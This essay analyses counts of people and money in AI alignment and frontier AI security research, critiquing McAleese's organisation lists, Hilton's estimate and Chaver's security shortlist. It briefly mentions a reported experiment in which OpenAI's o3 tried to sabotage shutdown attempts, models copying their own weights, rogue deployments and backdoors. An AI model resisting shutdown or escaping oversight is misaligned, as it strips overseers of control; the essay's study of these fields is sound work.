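# Estimating Headcount and Spending on AI Security and Alignment Research

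## What is counted: alignment research, AI security and neglectedness

Funders and career advisers use counts of the people and money in AI safety research to help decide where more of both should go. They look especially at technical alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and frontier AI security, which protects the most capable systems from thieves and saboteurs. The counts are few and informal. One from 2025 estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety (one full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person working full time for a year). In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) later gave a personal estimate that something like 40 to 60 FTEs work on securing AI infrastructure.

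The two figures, which together make it look as if almost no one works on AI security, were counted differently. The 600 comes from a list of organisations, with a guess at how many staff at each do safety work. Chaver started with a list of problems, looked for organisations working on each, and guessed how many people had contributed. The ratio between the figures is hard to interpret without knowing what each count includes, which depends on loosely defined terms and on units that people swap without noticing.

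### Alignment, safety and frontier security

Technical alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and says that current work leans towards behaviour. An alignment researcher might measure how often a chatbot reinforces its users' harmful beliefs, then look for a training method that stops it from doing so.

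Technical AI safety is a wider category, and most headcounts use it. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, include research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful" and exclude research on policy. The category covers tests for dangerous capabilities, as well as control, which means monitoring a system after its release and intervening when it misbehaves. The 2025 count is similarly broad. Its 600 FTEs include groups that evaluate models, companies that do interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and a few AI security firms, so it is not a count of alignment researchers, although it is easy to quote as one.

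No authority sets the boundaries between these fields. Bengio and colleagues note in their glossary that different authors use non-equivalent definitions, and that the glossary's definitions apply only to their own document. These differences make it harder to add up headcounts from several sources.

Frontier AI security means protecting the weights, code and computing hardware of the most capable AI systems from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explained that weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost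 an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief pays only the running cost. A thief can also remove the safety training that the developer put in before release (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights), so theft can undo successful alignment work.

Besides the theft of weights, Thiergart worried about two other threats. An attacker could steal algorithmic secrets, the tricks that make training work, which are hard to guard because they may amount to a couple of lines of code. An attacker could also corrupt a model or its training data without stealing anything.

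### Three meanings of "AI security"

Outside this specialist use, "AI security" covers much more, and two people who say they work on it may be doing almost entirely different things.

AI security can mean protecting the developer's systems and weights. Chaver uses the classical definition, "protecting information systems against unauthorized use". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) quotes a similar definition from the International AI Safety Report, which includes resilience to cyberattacks and to leaks of a model's source code. The work includes encrypting weight files, reducing the number of people who can read them, and monitoring the network for large transfers.

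AI security can also mean making models resist manipulation through their ordinary inputs, which doesn't require breaking into the developer's network. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads the text obeys them. Lin and colleagues classify this as security, together with theft, because they sort risks by intention, with safety covering accidents and security covering adversaries. In their example, a checksum, a short number computed from a message, lets the receiver detect accidental corruption, but an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Detecting that requires a code that depends on a secret key. Bengio and colleagues treat defences against prompt injection as one of many methods for building trustworthy systems, and therefore as part of technical AI safety. RAND includes prompt injection only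 when it allows the attacker to execute code.

Finally, "AI security" can mean defending society against attacks that use AI. The target is now a hospital, a power grid or the public at large, and the developer's own weights may be perfectly safe, or free for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues gave this work, which they call societal resilience, a separate place in their 2026 agenda because incidents of misuse had grown. It includes patching vulnerable software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. (There is a still looser usage. As Chaver observes, people in policy have lately begun to write "AI security" where they used to write "AI safety", in which case the phrase covers everything so far.)

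The total depends heavily on which of these meanings is used. Chaver estimates that 150 to 200 people contribute to securing critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attack, more than the roughly 120 people counted in the whole AI infrastructure shortlist from which the 40 to 60 FTEs come. Including the defence of society therefore makes security look rather well staffed. Including work on manipulation would count many people twice, because many who study jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) already appear in counts of technical AI safety. The narrow meaning is the right one for assessing whether frontier developers can keep hold of their systems, and "frontier AI security" is the better name for it.

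Even the narrow meaning is hard to apply when the intruder is the model itself, for example when a model tries to copy its own weights out of the data centre. Lin and colleagues assign misaligned objectives to safety, and the adversaries they list (hackers, criminals, states, malicious insiders) are all human, so by their test this looks like a safety failure. But limits on outgoing traffic would hinder both the model and a human spy, so Thiergart wants data centres to treat AI systems as a new type of insider threat. Chaver puts the detection of such rogue deployments on the security shortlist but excludes work that relies on heavy machine learning research, such as experiments on whether models scheme. Chaver therefore separates security from safety by technique, while Lin and colleagues separate them by intention. A researcher who designs ways to use an AI system safely without trusting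 it could reasonably appear in a safety count, a security count or both. Either category is acceptable, provided that the counter chooses one and states which.

### Security levels

People in frontier AI security commonly state their goals using five security levels, which RAND defined by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, including hobbyist hackers who attack at random. SL2 stops most professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort. SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 of them a year. SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". In May 2025 Thiergart guessed, without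 public data, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and starting on SL3. The original levels covered only the theft of weights, but RAND has since developed matching levels for algorithmic insights.

The attackers at each security level are much better defined than the measures needed to stop them. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. At higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already keep everyone out, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state. Because they disagreed so widely, nobody can say how many people SL5 would take.

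Most of those people would not be researchers either. RAND already calls for guarded data centres at SL2 and a programme against insider threats at SL3. The chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) leads a task force on SL5 with Thiergart, and IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* defines the level just as broadly, as cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security. Guards are indispensable to weight security but do no research, and alignment has no equivalent role, so a count of everyone who protects an AI company is a poor match for a count of alignment researchers. Chaver avoids the worst of this problem by counting only people who have significantly advanced the shortlisted problems with existential risk in mind, but this leaves out much of the routine work that a company's security depends on.

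### Units

Definitions determine who belongs in a count, but a counter must still choose what to add up, and that choice can change the total a lot. In a hypothetical example, a non-profit lists ten people on its staff page. In one year, three work only on weight security, four spend a quarter of their time on it, and three work on other things. An outside engineer joins the weight security project full time for six months. In January a funder promises the project $3 million over three years, and by December the project has spent $900,000. A cloud company also gives it 50,000 free hours on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

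| Unit | What the counter adds up | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| People | Everyone on the staff page | 10 |
| Contributors | Anyone who did some of the work, for however long | 8 |
| FTEs | Each person's share of a full-time year | 4.5 |
| Dollars committed | The whole promise, in the year the funder made it | $3 million |
| Dollars spent | Money that the project paid out that year | $0.9 million |
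| Computing power | Chip time that the project used | 50,000 GPU-hours |

Every total is correct, but comparing one team's contributors with another team's FTEs introduces errors. Chaver estimates that about 120 contributors amount to 40 to 60 FTEs, so such a comparison could be off by a factor of two to three. The SL5 task force, which Thiergart describes as a group of around 40 people from across the industry, could amount to 40 FTEs or to four, depending on how much of their week its members spend on it.

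Spending estimates have a similar problem. If a grant database records the whole hypothetical pledge under its first year, funding for that year looks more than three times as high as it was, and the next two years appear to have none. The borrowed chips appear in neither the headcount nor the accounts, although a team might have been unable to run its experiments without them.

FTEs are the best of these units for comparing the labour that goes into two fields. They are also the hardest to observe, because an outsider can read a staff page but has to guess how people divide their time. They also count all labour equally. Chaver thinks AI infrastructure security most lacks mid-career engineers from frontier developers, large cloud companies or national security agencies, but in FTEs such an engineer counts the same as a new graduate working the same hours.

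### Neglectedness

People usually count researchers and spending to judge neglectedness, which means how few resources a problem receives. They use it as a guide to how much an extra person or dollar would achieve, on the assumption that returns diminish. The first people to enter a field take the most promising questions, leaving later entrants to work on lesser ones or repeat what others have done. The twentieth researcher should therefore add more than the two-thousandth, if the problems are equally important and equally open to progress.

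Grantmakers use neglectedness to choose between problems. Chaver compared the importance of each line of security work with the investment and attention it already had, and advised against making AI red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) or critical infrastructure a top priority because, in Chaver's view, both are important but already have money, talent and awareness. Career advisers apply the same reasoning to where people should work. *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a guide for people with a background in security or machine learning, lists problems "with scope for existential harm but few experts", in the hope that some readers will take them up.

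The condition that problems be equally tractable tends to get too little attention. A field may be small because able people looked at it and saw no way forward. Chaver acknowledges one such objection, that a truly superintelligent system would evade any security measure, so everyone should work on alignment instead.

Returns may also rise before they fall. Chaver describes progress in security as a sequence in which a policy group defines an objective, a technical group builds the solution, and companies adopt it. Technical groups are often missing outside the AI companies. Where they are missing, another strategy paper may achieve very little, even if few people write them, while the first engineer able to build what earlier papers proposed could achieve a great deal. A single total for the field does not distinguish between these two kinds of work.

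An estimate of neglectedness also depends on whose resources it includes. AI companies have commercial reasons to protect what they spent hundreds of millions of dollars to make, and whatever they do for those reasons makes the problem less neglected, whether or not outsiders can see it. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that commercial motives are not enough. A backdoor that a foreign adversary plants for use in wartime does not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, and a company that pays for heavy security when its rivals do not falls behind them. If Nevo is right, the neglected part of frontier AI security is the work that companies have no commercial reason to do. Measuring that part would require knowing how much the companies already do.

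## Counting alignment researchers from lists of organisations

Alignment researchers are easier for outsiders to count than a company's security staff, because many of them work at organisations that name their people and publish what they do. Nearly all the public headcounts come from listing the organisations that work on AI safety, guessing how many FTEs at each do relevant work, and adding up the guesses. Anyone who also looks up when each organisation started can plot the total by year and fit a growth curve.

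Deciding which organisations to list and guessing how many researchers each one has both take judgement. For example, a professor who runs a university group might spend half her time on safety, and five of her eight students might write about it. One counter would enter 5.5 for the group, another would enter all nine people on its web page, and a third might leave it out because it calls itself a machine learning lab. Readers can't tell from the final total which of these choices the counter made.

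### The first counts

At the end of 2016, the field was so small that almost every researcher could have been listed by name. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a review from the Centre for Effective Altruism, lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably came next with three or four full-time equivalents (FTEs), most of whom had just joined, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had between 0.5 and 1.5. The DeepMind figure was based on anecdotes about hiring. The review covered only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, so it left out computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as verification, for other reasons.

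By 2022 the lists were longer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) starts from McAleese's own estimate for 2022 of about 300 FTEs in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. About 80 of the 300 came from a catch-all row for independent researchers, academics and people on training programmes. He filled that row by looking up each author who had written on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, over roughly six months.

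The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours was then telling its readers that about 300 people worked on reducing existential risk from AI. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised this to 400 FTEs, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, and said that the change reflected a better estimate and not a larger field. Hilton left out people who were still training for the work, engineers whose systems safety researchers merely happened to use, and AI ethics work that helps with existential risk only indirectly. The estimate combined three others:

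| Starting point | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's 2022 list, adapted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

Hilton took the geometric mean of each column, the cube root of the product of its three numbers. That gives about 312 technical and 107 governance FTEs, or roughly 420 in total. An ordinary average would have given a higher technical figure, 348 FTEs, because the geometric mean gives less weight to one high value.

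Leech's estimate is the highest because Leech assumes that some proportion of academic computer science is relevant to the problem, while the other two estimates start from named organisations. Including ordinary academics doubles or triples the technical estimate. Hilton's interval is wide enough to cover both approaches, but people who quote "400" usually leave the interval out.

Hilton's count uses McAleese's list as one of its three inputs, so the two counts do not independently confirm each other. Hilton also estimated that around 800 people worked in complementary roles, but the 90% interval, from 2 to 2,357, is too wide to tell us much. The whole estimate took about two days. Hilton thought more work would not help much, because the problem looked highly neglected whether there were 300 researchers or 400.

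### The 2025 count

McAleese repeated his count in September 2025. He used Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and summarises the results, to find organisations, and then visited their websites. For each one, he checked the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at the number of researchers. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, gave him more data.

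The first version listed 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs, of whom 620 worked at organisations that were still active. It also listed 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs. McAleese rounded these figures to 600 and 500, for a total of 1,100. In his fitted curves, the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of technical FTEs by 21%. The growth model from his 2022 post had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, which is 22% below 620.

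A reader then noticed that Apart Research, a non-profit that runs hackathons, appeared twice in the technical table, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese confirmed the mistake and replaced the two rows with one of 30. The revised post gives 629 technical FTEs, 604 of them active, and raises the non-technical count to 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. The correction removed 20 FTEs from the rows, but the published technical total fell by only 16 because the original rows added up to 649, not the 645 stated. The revised table still has the old total of 645 at the bottom. Errors of this size change the total little, but they do show that the table is one person's spreadsheet and that readers have checked only some of its rows.

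McAleese treats the new total as the true value for 2025 and compares the old model's forecast with it. But the new total is also an estimate, made by much the same method from a longer list. The forecast may have fallen short because the field grew faster than he expected, or because he searched more thoroughly the second time.

### Auditing the table

Six of the listed organisations account for 210 of the 604 active FTEs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 50, Anthropic 40, the evaluation group METR 31, Google DeepMind and Apart Research 30 each, and the interpretability company Goodfire 29.

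The numbers for the large AI companies are the hardest to believe. McAleese counts 40 researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, 90 in all, or about 15% of the active total. In his count, Goodfire, which started in 2024, has almost as many as Google DeepMind and nearly twice as many as OpenAI. Readers questioned these numbers, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had worked from the companies' research agendas and outputs, and had included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He agreed that he might have underestimated these fast-growing companies, and that staff who sometimes work on safety could add a lot to the effective total.

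Estimating staff from published research works well for a university group, which publishes most of its work, but less well for a company, where an engineer can spend a whole year training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and publish nothing. Companies also disclose little about how many people work on safety, so McAleese had few ways to check the estimates.

The table below shows how much the total shifts when one entry changes. Every row after the first starts from the revised total of 604.

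| Version of the count | Active technical FTEs |
|---|---|
| As first published, with Apart Research twice | 620 |
| Revised, with Apart Research once | 604 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI at 18 instead of 10 | 612 |
| Google DeepMind at 40 instead of 30 | 614 |
| All four AI companies doubled | 694 |
| Without the "AI security" organisations | 583 |
| Without the evaluation organisations | 504 |

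Plausible mistakes about single organisations barely change the total. Doubling the figures for all four companies adds only 15%. For the total to reach 1,000 through the companies alone, they would need 486 safety researchers between them, more than five times the number in the table. The count is therefore robust to mistakes about organisations already in the list, but it could still be badly wrong because of people the list misses.

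The choice of definition changes the total more. Three evaluation organisations (AISI, METR and Apollo Research) account for 100 FTEs, and a count of only alignment researchers might reasonably exclude them. The total falls to 476 without the evaluators, the security organisations, Epoch AI (which forecasts AI progress) and a small group that studies how bad futures could become permanent.

Of those 476, 122 work on interpretability and 11 on AI control. Another 190 are in a miscellaneous category, which McAleese describes as mostly empirical work on subjects such as jailbreaks, adversarial robustness and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that are better than they are at a task). The remaining 153 work on subjects such as the safety of language models, reinforcement learning and the theory of agents. The spreadsheet therefore supports a count of anywhere from about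 150 to about 480 alignment researchers, depending on how much of the interpretability, control and miscellaneous work counts as alignment. Readers can't narrow this range from the table because it puts each organisation in a single category. For instance, it counts all 40 people it lists at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, although McAleese says he was looking for technical safety teams in general.

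The "AI security" category has 21 FTEs at five organisations: Realm Labs and Palisade Research with 6 each, and Lakera, Virtue AI and Gray Swan AI with 3 each. None of the five is an AI company's own security team. Palisade is known for research on how models behave, including an experiment, described in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, in which OpenAI's model o3 tried to sabotage attempts to shut it down. The category therefore covers quite different work from the infrastructure work that Chaver put at 40 to 60 FTEs, and dividing 604 by 21 does not show that alignment has nearly 30 times as many people as frontier AI security.

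### Who is missing and who should not be there

The most damaging objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at Berkeley. He argued that McAleese had counted the people who work at AI safety organisations and presented this as the number of people who work on AI safety. Many academics do safety research in departments and labs that don't call themselves safety organisations. Some staff at safety organisations do other work, which inflates the count, but he still expected the total to be too low. He also said CHAI had about 18 technical FTEs, while the table lists 10 FTEs.

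McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field. He gave the example of a language model researcher who splits her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods, and who would be missing from his count. He said he might add an "other" category for such people. The critic pointed out that this would solve only part of the problem, since some of the missing researchers work on safety more or less full time but don't call it that.

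The 2022 count included a catch-all row of about 80 people. The 2025 table has no such row, although it lists MATS and many academic groups separately and has rows for two individuals. The difference between the 2022 figure of 300 and the 2025 figure of 600 therefore reflects both real growth and a change in who could be counted.

Chinese researchers are probably the largest identifiable group missing from the count. The same critic noted that many Chinese groups were absent, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. The technical table lists one Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. A method that starts with web searches and English-language team pages is likely to miss such groups, so the 2025 total is better read as a count of the English-speaking field plus a few others. Another reader thought dozens of organisations doing at least some safety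 work were missing. McAleese said he had not come across the ones this reader named and would add them.

On the non-technical side, by contrast, the complaints were that the counts were too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge pointed out that the table listed 25 FTEs for the centre, although it covers a broad range of ethics, governance and humanities topics. He thought perhaps a quarter of that work was specifically about the governance of transformative AI, which would reduce the entry to about 6. He suspected similar problems with other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which was listed with 15. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction at each organisation and might have guessed too high.

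McAleese had faced this complaint in 2022, when a reader objected that several broad institutes had only a few people working on AI safety. He cut the Leverhulme Centre's entry to 4, but in 2025 he listed it at 25. If the insider's guess is about right, the centre's relevant staff grew from about 4 to about 6 while its entry grew sixfold. Looser counting of this kind must explain some of the apparent growth in non-technical work from 100 FTEs to 500, though it would take a row-by-row comparison to say how much.

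Given these objections, the 604 is probably too low a count of people doing technical AI safety research, mainly because it undercounts academics, Chinese groups and company staff. The 500 could be too high or too low. It counts too many people at the broad institutes, but it has no entry for Anthropic's policy staff, although it lists 10 each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### The growth curve

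At 21% a year, the number of technical FTEs would double about every 3.6 years. To fit the curve, McAleese needed the size of each organisation in every year since 2010, which he did not have. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from its founding to its present size. In 2025 he assumed that it had always been its present size. His 2025 model therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started, and the total across organisations rises only when someone founds a new one. If Anthropic doubled its safety staff, the model would count the new hires as if they had joined in 2021.

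*Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a review from 2017, offers a rough check. The rows for organisations that existed by 2016 add up to 108 FTEs, including 45 at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to the review, the two companies together had perhaps five at the time. Growth from 5 to 45 in under nine years is nearly 30% a year, but the model assumes none. A reader who had been around in 2015 similarly objected to the model's estimate of about 50 FTEs for that year. He would have guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that the estimate was too high.

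Overcounting researchers in the early years lowers the measured growth rate, so 21% probably understates how fast the technical field grew. Groups missing from the table bias the rate in the other direction. The table records only three closures (MIRI's technical research, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a group at New York University), all in 2024. Small groups that opened and closed earlier would have left few traces for a web search to find in 2025. Including them would have raised the early totals and lowered the growth rate, but they would have had to employ many people to cancel out the overcount of about 40 researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

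Another reader argued that the latest count was probably too low, because McAleese had later found researchers missing from his earlier counts. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that estimate to more than 100. Extrapolating from these revisions, the reader suggested that the true number was 50% to 100% higher than the latest count, which would put the active total at roughly 900 to 1,200.

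McAleese replied that the newer count did include more organisations, but that he had also changed the model, which now gave higher values for early years. The comparison with 2017 suggests that the change of model accounts for much of the increase, since about 40 of the extra researchers in 2016 are attributed to two companies that had hardly any. The upward revision is therefore weak evidence of an undercount today, and the case for one rests on the people known to be missing from the count.

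Someone else thought that the plot for 2025 was beginning to level off. McAleese attributed this to the date, because organisations that started after September could not be in the data. Any such list will show too few organisations for the last year or two, because a new group needs time to put up a website and publish something before an outsider can find it.

McAleese found that a straight line fitted the headcount of non-technical organisations well, and also reported growth of about 30% a year. Linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls as the total rises, and the 30% must be some kind of average.

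### Counting authors instead

Alignment researchers can also be counted from publications instead of a list of organisations. This count can include a researcher who publishes on alignment from an ordinary university department, whether or not the department calls itself a safety group. In principle, counting authors could therefore correct the worst fault in McAleese's method.

The evidence so far is crude. Academics can label their Google Scholar profiles with their research interests. McAleese found 45 profiles labelled "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025, and takes this as evidence that the field has grown. It probably has, but adding a label takes almost no effort, and AI governance became much more fashionable to work on during those three years. A law professor who writes one article on chatbots can list "AI governance" beside five other interests, and will count as much as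 someone who works on nothing else.

In 2022 the labels added little to the list of organisations. Of the 45 people, McAleese found only about 8 who did not already work at an organisation he had counted. He has not published the same comparison for the 300, so it is unclear whether the list already covers most of them or misses many governance researchers.

The Alignment Forum shows a further problem with counting authors. McAleese fitted its posts to Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about how unequally researchers publish. If C people have published one item each, the number who have published X items is

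Y = C / Xⁿ

where n is usually about 2. For six months of posts in 2022 he found that C was about 80 and that n = 2.3 fitted best. The formula then predicts about 16 people with two posts, 6 with three, and so on, for a total of about 115 authors. Some 70% of them posted only once. A single post in half a year could come from a full-time researcher who publishes slowly, or from a student with a free weekend, and the author list doesn't show which. Counting authors therefore gives something close to a count of contributors, and turning it into FTEs takes the same guesswork about people's time that organisation lists need.

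The volume of research is an even worse guide to headcount. An analysis that McAleese cited in 2022 found that alignment preprints and Alignment Forum posts grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, or over 80% a year. In his model, the number of researchers grew by 28% a year over the same period. Posts increased much faster than preprints, so some of the difference probably reflects a new habit of posting short, informal work. A good headcount based on publications would have to identify individual authors, estimate how much of each one's output concerns alignment, and account for companies that publish selectively.

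### Figures from 2026

80,000 Hours no longer relies on Hilton's estimate of 400. Its career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". On power-seeking AI, 80,000 Hours cites the 2025 total of 1,100 but, like the CHAI researcher, objects that it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety, which makes it a likely undercount. It estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, though not all of them on the risk that AI systems seek power.

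The figures differ mainly because they cover different things. The 1,000 is for alignment and control, a narrower field than the technical AI safety that McAleese counted, yet it is well above his 604. The few thousand includes people who work on misuse, concentration of power and other dangers. 80,000 Hours presents both as rough judgements, without a breakdown like Hilton's from 2023, so readers can't tell how many academics or company staff it added.

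*How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an article for 80,000 Hours, describes the 2025 total of 1,100 as the number of people working on existential risks from AI, but McAleese's count is broader than that. His non-technical table includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, with 15 FTEs each, and both work largely on the effects that AI already has on society. Hilton's rules would have excluded most of that work. The difference between Hilton's 400 and Qureshi's 1,100 therefore reflects a looser definition as well as any growth over the three years.

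No row-by-row count from 2026 seems to have replaced McAleese's. At his growth rate, the 604 would have become about 730 by September 2026, but this could be too low, given the supply of new researchers. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people may complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety, but it is one of the most prestigious programmes, and fellows from shorter or remote ones may well leave the field more often. If even a quarter of the 2026 fellows found full-time research jobs in the field, they would add about as many people as McAleese's entire technical table.

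## Counting people who work on frontier AI security

The safety headcounts come from long lists of organisations that readers have checked for mistakes. For frontier AI security, there is little besides Chaver's estimate of about 120 contributors, or 40 to 60 FTEs. She made it while trying to work out, as a grantmaker, which security problems most needed people, which meant guessing how many people each one already had. She calls the work a "relatively shallow investigation" and presents the conclusions as her own opinion, not Coefficient Giving's position.

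The estimate dates from the winter of 2025–26. Chaver's post was online by 14 February 2026, and in it she uses the name Coefficient Giving, which Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025 (Klemin, 2025, *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*).

### From problems to people

Chaver sorted the security work that matters for very powerful AI into three groups: protecting AI systems and computing hardware from human attackers, protecting them from rogue AI (systems that act without their developers' permission), and responding to what AI can do in cyberattacks. She divided each group into problems, then listed organisations and estimated how many contributors each had.

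Starting from problems lets researchers split an organisation between categories, unlike the method of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. RAND, for example, works on both weight theft and ways to verify what a data centre is computing, so researchers can count some of its staff under each. Splitting risks counting the same person twice, since categories can overlap. Chaver notes, for instance, that work on securing AI-written code overlaps with work on using untrusted AI.

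The 120 contributors work on five problems, which she calls the AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist:

- protecting models from theft and tampering
- preventing misuse by controlling who has authority to use a model
- verifying what large computing clusters are doing, for instance to check that a country is keeping to a treaty
- getting useful work out of AI systems that nobody can fully trust
- preventing, detecting and responding to rogue deployments, in which an AI system runs without oversight

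Theft and tampering have a row each in her table, so the shortlist takes up six of the twelve rows.

| Group | Problem | On the shortlist? | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attackers | Theft of weights and algorithms | Yes | 30 to 40 |
| Human attackers | Tampering with models | Yes | 30 to 50 |
| Human attackers | Authorisation to prevent misuse | Yes | 2 to 10 |
| Human attackers | Compute verification | Yes | 20 to 30 |
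| Human attackers | AI red-teaming | No | 200 |
| Rogue AI | Using untrusted AI workers | Yes | 5 to 15 |
| Rogue AI | Rogue deployments | Yes | 1 to 5 |
| AI in cyberattacks | Measuring AI's hacking abilities | No | 70 to 80 |
| AI in cyberattacks | Recognising and reporting AI attacks | No | 5 to 10 |
| AI in cyberattacks | Securing critical infrastructure | No | 150 to 200 |
| AI in cyberattacks | Securing AI-generated code | No | 120 to 150 |
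| AI in cyberattacks | Watermarks, provenance and digital identity | No | 150 to 200 |

Chaver's examples of work show which problem each range belongs to. The range of 30 to 40 people, for instance, goes with implementing SL5 and regulating companies' security, and the range of 1 to 5 goes with monitoring a company's network boundary and planning a response to an escape. The only figure without a range, 200, most likely refers to red-teaming, which she describes as the exception in a group that is otherwise short of people.

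The shortlisted rows add up to between 88 and 150 contributors. The midpoint is 119, so her "about 120" looks like the sum of the rows, with nothing taken off for people who appear in more than one. All twelve rows add up to between 783 and 990, roughly seven times as many. The total therefore depends far more on where the counter draws the boundary of the field than on any error in a single row:

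| What the field includes | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Theft of weights and algorithms only | 30 to 40 |
| Theft and tampering | 60 to 90 |
| The shortlist without compute verification | 68 to 120 |
| The whole shortlist | 88 to 150 |
| The shortlist and AI red-teaming | 288 to 350 |
| Every row | 783 to 990 |

Several of these boundaries are defensible. Compute verification fits awkwardly under the narrow definition of frontier AI security because its main purpose is to show outsiders that a company or country is obeying a rule, and a developer could guard its weights perfectly while breaking a treaty. Red-teaming has the opposite problem, because it is left off the shortlist even though some of it belongs there. Most red-teaming probably concerns the manipulation of models through their ordinary inputs, but people who attack a developer's own network fit even a narrow definition. Moving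 a third of the red-teaming row onto the shortlist would raise the shortlist's total by more than half.

Contributors are also spread very unevenly across the shortlist. Theft, tampering and compute verification account for 80 to 120 of them, and the other three rows together account for 8 to 30. By midpoints, about 13 times as many people have worked on tampering as on rogue deployments, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 6 to 50 because the rogue deployments row has only 1 to 5 people. Someone choosing a security problem to work on would learn more from the individual rows than from the total.

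### From contributors to FTEs

Chaver doesn't explain how she converted 120 contributors into "something like 40-60" FTEs. The conversion implies that the average contributor spends between a third and a half of a working year on the shortlist. It also leaves out the uncertainty in the number of contributors, which ranges from 88 to 150. Applying the same fractions to that range gives 29 FTEs (a third of 88) to 75 FTEs (half of 150), and people who quote 40 to 60 should probably keep this wider range in mind.

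The fractions are guesses, and for some groups they look too high. The SL5 task force has six named team members, and IST puts the number of participants at about 50. If all six worked on it full time and each participant gave it one day a month, the task force would amount to fewer than 9 FTEs, or less than two months of work per person per year. Even this estimate is high, because one of the six is IST's chief executive and also has to run the institute. By contrast, an engineer hired by an AI company to protect its model weights may work on security full time. The right fraction for the field depends on the mix of these two kinds of contributor, which nobody has published.

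Another problem is that Chaver counts people who "have worked on" the shortlist, which could include someone who wrote a paper on secure data centres in 2024 and has since moved to another subject. An FTE figure should describe a particular year. If many of the 120 have moved on, fewer people worked on these problems in any one year than the total suggests.

### What the count leaves out

But three omissions lower the count. Chaver leaves out work that relies on heavy machine learning research, expects to have missed independent and non-public research, and counts only people who have significantly advanced these fields "with regards to existential risk".

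The machine learning exclusion matters most for tampering. Tampering includes planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when given a particular input. *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a follow-up guide to the shortlist, describes academic research on creating and detecting backdoors as popular, and notes that IARPA, the research agency for American intelligence, encourages it through the TrojAI project. A popular academic subject ought to have more than 30 to 50 contributors, so the tampering row must omit most of these academics, either because their work is machine learning or because they don't connect it with existential risk.

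The exclusion is also hard to apply consistently. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* is a programme for people who might start organisations to work on the shortlisted problems. The backgrounds it seeks include machine learning research on backdoors, tamper resistance and password locking, which hides some of a model's abilities from anyone without the password. A researcher who makes models harder to tamper with could therefore be accepted, even though the shortlist's headcount excludes that kind of work.

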